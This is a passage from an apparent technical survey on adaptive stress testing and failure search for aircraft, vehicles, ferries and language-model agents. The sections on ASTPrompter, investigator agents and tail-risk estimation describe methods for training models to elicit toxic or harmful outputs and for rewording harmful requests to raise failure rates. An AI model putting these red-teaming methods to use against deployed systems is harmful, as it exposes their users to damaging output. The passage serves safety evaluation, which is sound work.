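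This reward replaces the log probability in ordinary AST, so the labels changed the search's objective. Du and Driggs-Campbell compared it with a search that used only the distance measure. In one of two starting situations, the median share of unsafe moments on the failure paths rose from 21 to 32 per cent, as judged by a separate set of driving safety rules. They did not test whether the failures became more plausible, and nothing in the reward favours plausible ones. People would label a last-moment swerve by an oncoming car as dangerous, so this search would favour the kind of crash that likelihood was meant to filter out. To restore likelihood to the reward, the labellers would have to judge how normally the other drivers are behaving.

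## Language models as judges of what is plausible

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so a tester with no record of what users write could use that probability as $p(x \mid s)$ and run AST as usual. A search may try thousands of messages. The model can score them all quickly, while asking people how normal each one looks would be slow.

### Perplexity

A language model gives each token of a text a probability, given the tokens before it. For a message $x$ with $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

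$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens had a geometric average probability of 1 in 20. Researchers often report the logarithm, which is about 3.0 here. The lower the perplexity, the more ordinary the message is under that model.

AST adds up log probabilities, whereas perplexity averages them. Averaging removes the penalty on long paths, but it no longer ranks messages by probability. Suppose an odd request of 10 tokens has a log perplexity of 8, so its total log probability is −80. If the sender adds 30 tokens of polite stock phrases, each with a log probability of −0.5, the message becomes less probable, with a total of −95, but its log perplexity drops from 8 to 2.4. A search that favours low perplexity could therefore make a strange request look plausible by padding it.

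### ASTPrompter

*ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies AST to language models. One model is the system under test, and a second model supplies the disturbances. Each run starts from a harmless Reddit comment. The second model adds some text, the tested model continues it, and the two take three turns each. A run counts as a failure if a classifier rates the resulting text as toxic.

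The second model's reward for each turn is

$$\alpha\,R(\text{reply}) + \zeta\,R(\text{disturbance and reply}) + \gamma\,\frac{\log p(x \mid s)}{n}.$$

Here $R$ is the classifier's toxicity score, between 0 and 1, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability that the tested model assigns to the disturbance. The last term is the negative log perplexity, weighted by $\gamma$.

Hardy and colleagues chose the tested model's own probability because they wanted failures that the model could reach while writing by itself. It suits that purpose, but it does not measure how likely a user is to write the same text. Two agents built on the same model come closer to the original setting, but the other agent's messages also depend on its instructions and tool results, which are missing from the tested model's context when it scores those messages. The score may also steer the search away from real weaknesses.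 If a model handles a message badly because the message resembles nothing in the training data, the model will probably also assign it a low probability.

The table gives the log perplexity of the disturbances, then the average toxicity of the tested model's replies. In the first two columns, the second model is a copy of the tested one, before and after training. The human-written prompts come from a published collection intended to provoke toxic replies.

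| Tested model | Before training | After training | Human-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.08; 0.035 | 3.10; 0.331 | 4.45; 0.054 |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.46; 0.037 | 1.24; 0.192 | 4.21; 0.088 |
| TinyLlama | 2.57; 0.041 | 2.09; 0.878 | 5.73; 0.090 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.17; 0.030 | 2.80; 0.083 | 4.90; 0.104 |

Training made the replies about 3 to 21 times as toxic without making the disturbances noticeably less probable. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so the differences between models are uncertain. On Llama, the largest of the four, the human-written prompts still produced more toxic replies than the trained disturbances. A GPT-2 model trained only against GPT-2 raised Llama's average toxicity to 0.447, with a log perplexity of 4.94. The likelihood term kept the search away from much more damaging disturbances.

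The weight $\gamma$ controls this tradeoff. When Hardy and colleagues set it to zero for GPT-2, average toxicity rose from 0.331 to 0.736 and log perplexity from 3.10 to 3.97. In the published version, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2025) vary a single setting to trace a frontier between success and perplexity. They report a 5.1-fold increase in success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with inputs 2.1 times as likely under that model.

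Ordinary AST ranks failures only by likelihood, but here a more toxic reply can compensate for a less likely disturbance. If $\alpha$ is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.1 and $\zeta$ is 0, an increase of 0.5 in toxicity offsets an increase of 5 in log perplexity. For a disturbance of 20 tokens, that increase in log perplexity makes the disturbance about $10^{43}$ times less likely. A reader therefore needs to know $\gamma$ before calling any result the most likely failure.

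One choice of weights has an exact meaning. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train a model to find inputs that lead a target model to a given output. Their objective adds the log probability of the output, the log probability of the input under the target model, and a term that rewards variety. If the last two terms both have a weight of 1, the best possible result is to sample inputs from

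$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x),$$

where $y$ is the unwanted output. This is the failure distribution with the target model's text probabilities as the disturbance model. If the variety term has a weight of zero instead, the best result is the single most probable combination of input and output, as in AST. Both versions use the total log probability of the input, not the average per token.

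### Planners with rule-based disturbances

In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues apply AST to language models that choose actions for a car, a lunar lander and a robot in a crowd. The search freezes the simulation at one moment and changes the description the planner receives. In the driving test, fixed rules allow nine changes, including removing one of four kinds of sensor reading, adding noise, and reordering the details. Together, these changes produce 240 possible descriptions of each moment.

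For every description that it tries, the search asks the planner for five decisions and calculates how undesirable they are. One measure is how much the five decisions disagree, and another is how badly they score in the simulator. The reward for each change is

$$r_k = U(s_{k+1}) - U(s_k),$$

where $U$ is the undesirability and starts at zero. Over a whole sequence, these rewards add up to the final value of $U$, so the search prefers the worst outcome however many changes it took.

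This reward does not measure likelihood, so a description counts as plausible if the rules can produce it and implausible if they cannot. The rules exclude nonsensical road scenes, but under them the loss of three sensors is as plausible as a new word order. If each sensor failed independently once in 1,000 journeys, all three would fail together once in a billion journeys. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a tester could penalise the removal of sensors that rarely fail.

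That change would make the results easier to use. When the search covered all the descriptions, a small Llama model gave at least three different decisions in 60 per cent of them, and a Qwen model did so in 24 per cent. The three planners tested averaged about 105 unstable descriptions per scene. An engineer would need some way to decide which to look at first, and the frequency of a sentence is much harder to measure than the failure rate of a sensor.

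### Why text probability is not behaviour frequency

A language model gives high probability to fluent text that resembles its training data. A customer's message of three abbreviated words may get a low score, even if half the customers write that way.

A related problem is that specific details make ordinary messages improbable. Suppose half the customers who cancel an order include its eight-digit number. Each number is about equally likely, so a message with one particular number is 100 million times less probable than all cancellations with a number combined. A search that scores single messages would avoid every message with a number and report failures in which the customer gives none. To correct this, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all messages that ask for the same thing, as with failure paths that share a cause.

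The score also depends on the model that calculates it. In the study by Hardy and colleagues, the average log perplexity of the human-written prompts ranged from 4.21 under GPT-2 XL to 5.73 under TinyLlama (perplexities of 67 and 308). Differences in how the models divide text into tokens and in the replies that came before each prompt may explain some of this gap. People behaved the same way in both cases, so at least one score is a poor guide to their behaviour.

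The most probable text is also unlike most text. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are more than $10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads, so a result with 60 heads is common and a run of 100 heads practically never happens. There are likewise far more ways to write an ordinary message than an extremely predictable one.

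The results for GPT-2 XL suggest that a search moves towards such text. Its disturbances had an average log perplexity of 3.46 before training and 1.24 after, which correspond to probabilities of about 3 and 29 per cent per token. The trained disturbances were much more predictable than the text that GPT-2 XL normally produces, while the human-written prompts were less predictable than that text. Those prompts are an imperfect sample of human writing because the people who wrote them were trying to provoke the model. A tester with some real messages could penalise perplexity above or below their usual level, instead of rewarding the lowest value. The search would then produce more natural text, but the tester still wouldn't know how often people make a particular request.

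Text probability is almost useless for judging how likely a tool fault is. A timeout message is a fixed string with the same perplexity whether the tool fails every hour or once a year. If a price feed returns yesterday's price of 12 euros instead of today's 14, a language model may assign both numbers equal probability.

### Simulated and real users

A user simulator can represent more of a person's behaviour than a score for single messages, because it also covers when the person gives information, changes a request or gives up. A tester could run it many times and treat the frequency of each behaviour as its probability. Two studies from 2026 compared simulators with people on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to help customers with airline bookings and retail orders.

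#### Size and direction of the gap

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators as the customer, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty in following the role-play instructions.

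In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as an agent on 18 retail tasks, with either people or GPT-4o as the user. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks that the agent never completed in five simulated runs to tasks that it always completed, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50 per cent by design. They recruited about 40 people for nearly every group they compared, in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and gave each person four tasks. The average success rate with people in the United States was 45.2 per cent.

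The averages are similar, but the results for particular groups of tasks differ more, in both directions. The agent succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had never completed with simulated users, and only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent. Chance probably explains part of the first difference. A task with a true success rate of 15 per cent has a 44 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the hardest tasks would have looked easier in another five simulated runs. The same effect cannot easily explain the second difference, because the simulated average over all 115 retail tasks was about 68 per cent, and new runs would tend to move the 60 per cent tasks up towards it. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could account for much of the drop.

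The agent's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. Across all the retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation above 3 points.

#### Differences in behaviour

For a failure search, the frequency of each behaviour matters more than the average success rate. Zhou and colleagues found that 29.0 per cent of people's turns were short, compared with 1.0 per cent when GPT-4o simulated the user. Suppose an agent fails when a customer sends three short replies in a row. If turns are independent, the probability is about 1 in 41 for people and 1 in a million for the simulator. A search that used the simulator's frequencies would underestimate the probability of this failure by a factor of about 24,000.

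The simulator was also polite in 49.0 per cent of turns, against 15.3 per cent for people, and it changed its approach in 19.1 per cent, against 8.4 per cent. Other simulators included more details, such as order numbers, in each turn than people did. These differences make the agent's work easier, because a real customer may leave out details and then become angry when something goes wrong.

Simulated conversations can also point engineers to the wrong cause of failure. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the simulated failures and the user alone for 40.0 per cent. In the conversations with people, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5 per cent and the user alone for 62.2 per cent. A team that relied on the simulator would focus on how the agent carries out clear requests, although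 the more common problem with people was an unclear or incomplete request.

#### Differences between people

No single simulator matched every group equally well. Averaged across the difficulty levels, simulated success rates differed from real ones by 11.7 percentage points for American participants who spoke Standard American English and by 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, at 39.4 per cent compared with 50.6 per cent. A tester would therefore need a mixture of simulated users, with each group weighted by its share of the service's actual customers.

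Changing a simulator's instructions does not reliably close the gap between simulated and real users. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the gap for some of the worst-matched groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tried them on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the simulated success rates moved further from the real ones.

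In both studies, people played a customer with a goal that the researchers had written. Someone whose own flight is at stake may behave differently, and the tasks do not show how often real customers have each goal. The automatic success check is another weakness, because people thought that 70.6 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded. A search that relied on it would report many failures that customers do not regard as failures.

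### Estimating and forecasting rare outputs

Another group of methods estimates how often a model will produce a bad output, including outputs too rare to appear in ordinary testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines the problem for small models that always choose their most probable output. The tester specifies a distribution over inputs and estimates what share of them leads to a given output. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the output, gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and both did better than plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) moves the search from text to those internal values. It also introduces a measure of accuracy that can handle estimates of zero and can penalize underestimates more than overestimates.

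#### The chance of a bad reply to one query

Most deployed models can give different replies to the same query, so let $Q(c)$ be the probability of a bad reply to a query $c$. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate $Q(c)$ by importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They draw replies from an altered copy of the model that fails more often. The tester needs access to the model's internals and a reliable way to recognise a bad reply.

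In a test of five models on 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most probable reply to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0 per cent of them. For most requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing their meaning. For one request to a Qwen model, the probability of a harmful reply was 1 in 5,000 in the original wording and 45 per cent in the riskiest new one. The overall failure probability therefore depends on how often users choose each wording:

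$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\left[Q(c)\right],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of queries. If 1 in 100 users chose the riskiest wording and the rest chose the original, the average risk would be about 4.7 in 1,000. If only 1 in 10,000 chose it, the risk would be about 2.5 in 10,000. The estimates of $Q$ are the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from $D$.

For longer conversations, Angell and colleagues propose drawing the first query from data and each later one from a user simulator. Their formula applies a correcting weight to each of the model's replies but not to the user's messages. If the simulator almost never sends short messages, the estimate will almost entirely miss the failures that such messages cause, however many samples the tester draws.

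#### From a small test to a large deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of test queries to predict the worst query in a much larger set. Let $q(n)$ be the value of $Q$ that 1 query in $n$ exceeds. Results from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample, suggest that for large $n$

$$-\log q(n) \approx C n^{-k}.$$

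The tester fits $C$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest test queries and extends the curve. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries fail at least 1 in a million times, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 1 in 10,000 times. The logarithm of the failure probability shrinks in magnitude by a third each time $n$ grows tenfold, so the riskiest 1 in 10,000 should fail at least 0.2 per cent of the time, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 at least 1.7 per cent.

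Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all settings of this test, their forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. They also generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in different jobs and forecast how likely the worst set was to make a model choose a harmful action in a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points. Such instructions partly explain why different companies' agents behave differently, so a tester could use the method on variation between agents as well as between users.

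The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which Jones and colleagues write as $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}} = \mathcal{D}_{\text{deploy}}$. This was true in their experiments because one model generated all the queries and the researchers split them at random. Angell and colleagues also split their rewordings at random when they tested a similar forecast.

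If the riskiest queries are ten times as common in use as in the test, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 in use corresponds to the riskiest 1 in 100,000 in the test. In the example above, the failure probability at that level would then be 1.7 per cent instead of the forecast 0.2 per cent. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a trial release, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users may find new uses for a model.

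### Checking a score against held-out logs

A tester can check any of these substitutes for a disturbance model by comparing its predictions with logs not used to build it. The tester has to compare classes of behaviour, such as "changes the date after confirming", because few exact messages appear twice. A simulator predicts the share of each class directly. To test perplexity, the tester could sample messages from the scoring model and sort them into the same classes, or check whether classes with lower perplexity are more common.

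If $q(b)$ is the predicted probability of class $b$ and the logs contain $N$ occasions with classes $b_1,\dots,b_N$, a standard measure of accuracy is the average log probability

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(b_i).$$

A higher value is better. The tester should also calculate it for a simple alternative, such as each class's share in the previous month. If a language model predicts the logs worse than last month's shares do, the tester has no reason to use the model for common behaviours.

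The logs should be more recent than the scoring model, since its training data may include public conversation datasets. They should also come from the current version of the agent, because users respond to what it does. Zhou and colleagues recommend separating the human conversations used to improve a simulator from those used to test it. AST needs probabilities that depend on the state, so the tester should check how often users give up after a failed payment as well as how often they give up overall.

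A tester can check these predictions against logs only down to a certain frequency. In 50,000 conversations, a behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear about five times. A count of five is consistent with any rate between about 1 in 31,000 and 1 in 4,300, so two scores that differed by a factor of five could both fit the logs. For rarer behaviours, the tester would have to assume that scores that are accurate for common requests are also accurate for unusual ones.

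## Comparisons in which a different distribution or search gave different failures

Two distributions can both fit a tester's logs but assign different probabilities to rare events. The tester then needs to know whether the choice between them changes which failures a search reports. Experiments on aircraft, cars, trucks and ferries provide some evidence, but most changed several things at once, so a different result can come from the distribution, the search program or the definition of failure.

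### Different encounters, same aircraft systems

The clearest evidence about distributions comes from ACAS X, the collision avoidance system the FAA developed to replace TCAS. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran both systems on three large sets of simulated encounters, and Lee and colleagues reproduce the results.

| Encounter set | Encounters | Near collisions with TCAS | Near collisions with ACAS X | Fall in risk |
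|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM, from the radar-based model | 6.0 million | 2.2 in 10,000 | 1.7 in 10,000 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.4 in 10,000 | 3.6 in 10,000 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 in 10,000 | 187 in 10,000 | 54% |

Each comparison used the same two systems and did not involve a search for failures, so the encounters must explain the difference between 17 and 54 per cent. TCAS fails about 190 times as often on SA01 as on the radar-based set, so SA01 must contain far more dangerous encounters. If 1 real encounter in 1,000 resembled SA01 and the rest resembled the radar-based set, ACAS X would lower the risk by 25 per cent, and if 1 in 100 did, by 43 per cent. A regulator can conclude from any of the three sets that ACAS X is safer, but needs to know how common the dangerous encounters are to say how much safer.

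Lee and colleagues used AST to find out how ACAS X fails. Their searches reached a near collision from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. These figures are not failure rates. The two-aircraft searches started from the radar-based model and ran for 2,000 iterations each. The three-aircraft searches ran for only 1,000 iterations each and started from a hand-made model called Star, which spaces the aircraft evenly around a circle, points them all at its centre, and draws their speeds, altitudes and climb rates uniformly from fixed ranges. Because the number of aircraft and the number of iterations also differed, the results do not isolate the effect of the starting model, and chance alone could explain a gap of seven in a hundred.

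Some of the two-aircraft near collisions involved sharp turns, but none of the three-aircraft ones did, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the Star model. The three-aircraft searches also found a failure that cannot occur with two. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, each can receive conflicting messages from the other two, and all three then fly at the same climb rate while they converge. This problem is very rare, but the developers already knew about it and were working on it. A test with one buying agent and one selling agent would likewise miss any failure that requires a third agent.

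#### What the pilot model left out

Lee and colleagues judged some of the failures to be even rarer in practice than their model implied. In these cases, two aircraft were about to pass each other at different altitudes when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. The real system warns pilots about nearby traffic well before it tells them to climb or descend, which makes such blunders less likely. The simulator left out these early warnings.

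The simulated pilots also obeyed every instruction, responding to the first after 5 seconds and to later ones usually after 3. Londner and Moss found that real pilots often do not respond. The model therefore made sudden manoeuvres too likely and gave ignored instructions a probability of zero, so no search could have reported a failure caused by one. The model learned from radar data how aircraft move, but this did not prevent either error, because both concern how pilots react to the system under test.

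#### Densities from different encounters

Lee and colleagues give a probability density for each near collision and describe one with a density of $1.5 \times 10^{-9}$ as more likely than two others, at $6.6 \times 10^{-12}$ and $2.2 \times 10^{-14}$. The densities do not support this comparison, because they leave out how rarely aircraft get into each set of starting positions. The highest density is about 230 times the next one, so the order of those two near collisions would reverse if the first one's starting positions were 1,000 times rarer than the second's.

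The encounters also lasted 40, 41 and 50 seconds, so their densities are products over different numbers of random draws, and ranking them by density gives an order that depends on the units. The number of draws may differ even between paths with the same duration and starting positions, because a pilot who is following an instruction no longer chooses a climb rate at random.

### Different sensor noise, same crosswalk

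*Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) comes closer to changing only the prior. Its program searches for a short rule for the disturbances, such as "the pedestrian keeps accelerating at this rate", that makes a simulated car hit a pedestrian. It evolves 1,000 candidate rules over 30 generations and favours those whose collisions have a high probability density.

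They ran it on the same crossing with two settings for the noise in the car's measurements of the pedestrian. The standard deviations were 0.2 metres for position and 0.5 metres per second for speed in the first setting, and 1 metre and 1 metre per second in the second. The assumed variation in the pedestrian's acceleration was the same in both.

With the small errors, the reported collision needed almost no disturbance. The pedestrian walked at a nearly constant speed and hit the car as it passed. With the large errors, the rule also contained a constant error of 0.26 metres per second in the pedestrian's measured speed, and the car misjudged where the pedestrian was. An engineer would probably examine the car's driving decisions after the first result and its sensors after the second.

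However, the prior may not fully explain the change. The first collision probably also happens when the sensor errors are zero. If so, it was still possible with the larger noise and would have had a higher density there than the collision the program reported. The program may have missed it, or may have rejected its rule because larger random errors sometimes prevented the collision. The published likelihoods of $9.4 \times 10^{-3}$ and $1.3 \times 10^{-23}$ cannot be used to decide whether the prior explains the change, because the larger noise lowers the highest possible density by a factor of 100 at every time step. Corso and Kochenderfer also chose both settings by hand, so the experiment does not show what a prior learned from real sensors would have changed.

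They also tested a left turn across the path of an oncoming car, keeping the probability of each disturbance fixed. When the oncoming car started at 10 metres per second, in the reported failure it accelerated hard and hit the turning car near the end of the turn. When the oncoming car started from the same place at 20 metres per second, in the reported failure it signalled a turn and then drove straight on. The starting state can therefore affect the reported failure even if nothing else in the prior changes.

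### Different searches, same distribution

Lee and colleagues ran tree search and plain random sampling on the same aircraft model with the same computing time. Across 100 encounters, tree search found more near collisions as the time limit rose, while random sampling found none at any limit they tried.

Two successful searches can also disagree, as in the truck experiment by Warner and colleagues. A vehicle cuts in front of the truck while errors distort its measured position. The spread of these errors is taken from a specification limit. Plain sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs of the commercial truck, but a simple driver model collided in 40.1 per cent of runs under the same method. By the 3/n rule, the commercial truck's collision rate under this noise is below about 1 in 670.

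Warner and colleagues then trained an AST program and a diffusion-based failure sampler on the same noise model and ran each 300 times. AST caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of its runs, with an average log probability of −2,870. The failure sampler caused one in 3.1 per cent, with an average of −1,491. AST is meant to find the most likely failure, but its typical collision was much less likely than the sampler's. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because each log probability is summed only up to the collision, so the gap could come from longer runs as well as from larger errors.

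#### Why a trained policy can prefer unlikely failures

Part of the explanation is that the truck program learned a policy, whereas tree search keeps the single best path it has seen. A policy chooses the errors at each step and has to earn a high reward on average over many runs. Leaving out a further penalty based on distance, its average reward is

$$\bar{L} - (1-q)\,\alpha,$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average log probability, $q$ is the share of runs that end in a collision, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for a run that does not.

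Warner and colleagues set the penalty $\alpha$ to 5,000. If the published averages are typical of all runs, the AST policy scores $-2{,}870 - 0.054 \times 5{,}000$, or −3,140. A policy that matched the failure sampler would score $-1{,}491 - 0.969 \times 5{,}000$, or about −6,340. The AST policy scores higher, even though its collisions are less likely, because it collides far more reliably. On these figures, the ranking would reverse only if $\alpha$ were below about 1,500. A tester who wants the most likely failure should therefore save the best path found at any point in training, as well as sampling from the final policy.

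Before the main experiment, Warner and colleagues tried four values of the penalty.

| Penalty for a run without a collision | Runs with a collision | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | −2,465 |
| 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 |
| 5,000 | 55% | −3,951 |
| 10,000 | 96% | −5,360 |

The smaller penalties produced more likely noise and fewer collisions than the largest one, as the calculation suggests. But raising the penalty from 1,000 to 5,000 reduced the share of collisions, and raising it from 500 to 1,000 made the noise more likely. Each setting had only 300 episodes of training. Warner and colleagues also changed one parameter at a time, so the table can't show how the penalty interacts with the others.

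Some of those other parameters had effects of similar size. With the penalty at 10,000, a slower update of one of the program's internal networks raised the average log probability from −5,360 to −3,219, and the collision rate rose to 99 per cent. A higher learning rate gave an average of −1,186, with collisions in only 3 per cent of runs. These settings changed how plausible the reported failures were, although they have nothing to do with the plausibility of a sensor error.

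The AST collisions also resembled each other, falling into three groups. Their typical noise pattern included a push to the right that was not needed to cause the collision, and an engineer could mistake that push for part of the cause. The failure sampler's collisions were more varied, but it produced only nine in 300 runs. In four of them, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues classify the other five as planner failures, which are too few to show how common each kind is.

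### Different definitions of failure

Collisions that the system could not have avoided were a larger problem in tests of small passenger ferries. In *Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System*, Hjelmeland, Mengshoel and colleagues (2022) used AST to control another vessel near an autonomous ferry. The ferry was not responsible for most of the collisions they first found. They then reformulated the search in four ways to find more relevant failures. *Speeding up Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lytskjold and Mengshoel, 2023) reports that the four versions used different reward functions, and that the 2022 study examined how each affected the types of failure found.

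Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, in *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, had a similar result with a ferry that avoids collisions by changing speed but not course. Most of the failures they first found were vessels ramming the ferry while it stood still. They redefined a failure as a collision in which the ferry was also moving.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, did this more formally for a car at a crosswalk. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that classifies each action as proper or improper. A collision counted as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a chosen share of the time steps. (As printed, the formula also penalises a safe run more heavily if the car behaved improperly for longer, which contradicts the explanation in the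 text. The sign is probably a misprint.)

They trained the search with and without this rule, keeping the same penalty for unlikely disturbances, and drew 1,000 runs from each version. Without the rule, the car was usually not at fault. In one example, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the rule, every collision included some improper behaviour, and in most of them the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it.

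#### The prior behind the blameless failures

The disturbance models probably contributed to these blameless collisions. The average pedestrian at the crosswalk keeps walking in the same direction whatever the car does, so walking into the side of a car carries almost no penalty. Vatle and colleagues draw each vessel's speed and heading from truncated normal distributions, with the initial heading the most likely. Their vessels do not try to avoid the ferry, although most real captains would. A prior that included this avoidance would have made many of the ramming collisions unlikely without changing the definition of failure.

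Redefining failure leaves the unrealistic behaviour in the model. In one collision that met the new definition, a vessel heading almost due west turned almost due south, towards the ferry, seven seconds before impact. Vatle and colleagues acknowledge that the realism of the failures they found is debatable because the other vessels often behave irrationally.

The new definition can also hide failures. Vatle and colleagues note that their search could not find cases where the ferry stops for a stationary object and never moves again. A test of purchasing agents that counted only wrong orders as failures would have the same problem, because an agent that refused every order would pass.

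How the search controlled the ferry simulator mattered much less. In 50,000 episodes, Vatle and colleagues found 4,493 failures when the search had access to the simulator's state and set disturbances directly, and 4,035 when it could set only the random seeds. These totals do not show whether the two versions found the same kinds of failure.

### Failures that only a new version has

A tester deciding whether to install an update can ask the narrower question of which failures the new version has that the old one avoids. Differential AST searches both versions side by side, giving the two simulators the same starting state and random seeds. The versions meet the same disturbances until they behave differently, after which each simulator draws disturbances that depend on its own state.

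The total reward for a pair of runs is

$$R_E\left(\mathbb{1}_{\text{new fails}} - \mathbb{1}_{\text{old fails}}\right) - d_{\text{new}} + d_{\text{old}} + \sum_t \left(\log p^{\text{new}}_t + \log p^{\text{old}}_t\right),$$

where $R_E$ is the failure bonus and $d$ is the distance by which a version missed failure, or zero if it failed. The search therefore tries to bring the new version to failure while keeping the old one as far from failure as possible.

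The 28 near collisions that Lee and colleagues found with ACAS X but not TCAS came from this kind of search. When they swapped the two systems, the search found 39 near collisions with TCAS but not ACAS X, from 22 of 2,700 starting situations, compared with 10 for ACAS X. Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that this result agreed with the direct simulations. The number of starting situations is the better measure because near collisions from the same start are often similar. If the two systems were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 22 to 10 about once in 20 comparisons.

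The reported failures also depended on what the developers wanted to know. The ACAS X team already knew about failures in which pilots accelerate heavily against an instruction and wanted to see others, so Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues added a strong penalty for that behavior in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*.

#### Counting a disturbance twice

The reward adds the log probabilities from both simulators, so it counts a disturbance twice if it happens before the versions diverge. Suppose users enter the wrong date 1 time in 100, and this makes the new version of a booking agent fail but not the old one. Both simulators include the wrong date, so the search scores this failure as if its probability were 1 in 10,000.

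Suppose also that the new version asks an extra question and fails if the user gives an answer that has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The old version never asks the question, so the rare answer counts only once. If the rest of both conversations is ordinary, the search scores this failure as 1 in 1,000 and reports it first, although the wrong date is ten times as common. The tester could drop the old version's log probability from the reward, but the search might then pick an extremely lucky run for the old version. It would be safer to collect the differences first and then rank them by their probability under the new version alone.

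#### Using it for model updates

Differential AST does not require a probability for the update itself. But it is designed to ignore failures that both versions share, so the tester also needs an ordinary search.

Random variation in language models' outputs can also make a search report differences between the old and new versions of an agent that the update did not cause. Suppose two identical copies of an agent each fail a certain request in 10 per cent of runs. In 9 per cent of paired runs, only the copy labelled "new" will fail, so a search for such pairs will find many of them. The tester should therefore retest each reported difference many times and also run the search on two copies of the old version, to see how many differences appear without an update. Both checks require continued access to the old version, which a supplier may withdraw.

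### An experiment that varies only the prior

None of these experiments compares a prior learned from data with a hand-set one while keeping the search fixed. For aircraft, it would be simple to run two-aircraft searches with the radar-based model and with a two-aircraft version of the Star model, using the same number of iterations and the same random seeds.

The twenty purchasing agents would make a good first test for agent ecosystems because the correct rankings can be calculated by hand. The tester would keep the agents, the failure definition and the set of possible disturbances fixed, and change only whether the prior treats updates as shared or independent. A search for the most likely path should report the faulty update if the prior treats updates as shared and the bulk instruction if it treats them as independent, so any other result would mean the search is faulty.

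The tester could then move to real language-model agents, where nobody knows the right answer, in two stages.

#### Scoring the same runs under each prior

The tester draws one pool of, say, 10,000 disturbance sequences from a sampling distribution $q$ that makes every kind of disturbance fairly common. The simulator runs each sequence five times to average over the agents' randomness. Let $y_i$ be the share of those five runs that end in a failure of class $C$. The estimated probability of that class under prior $p_k$ is

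$$\hat{P}_k(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\frac{p_k(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)}.$$

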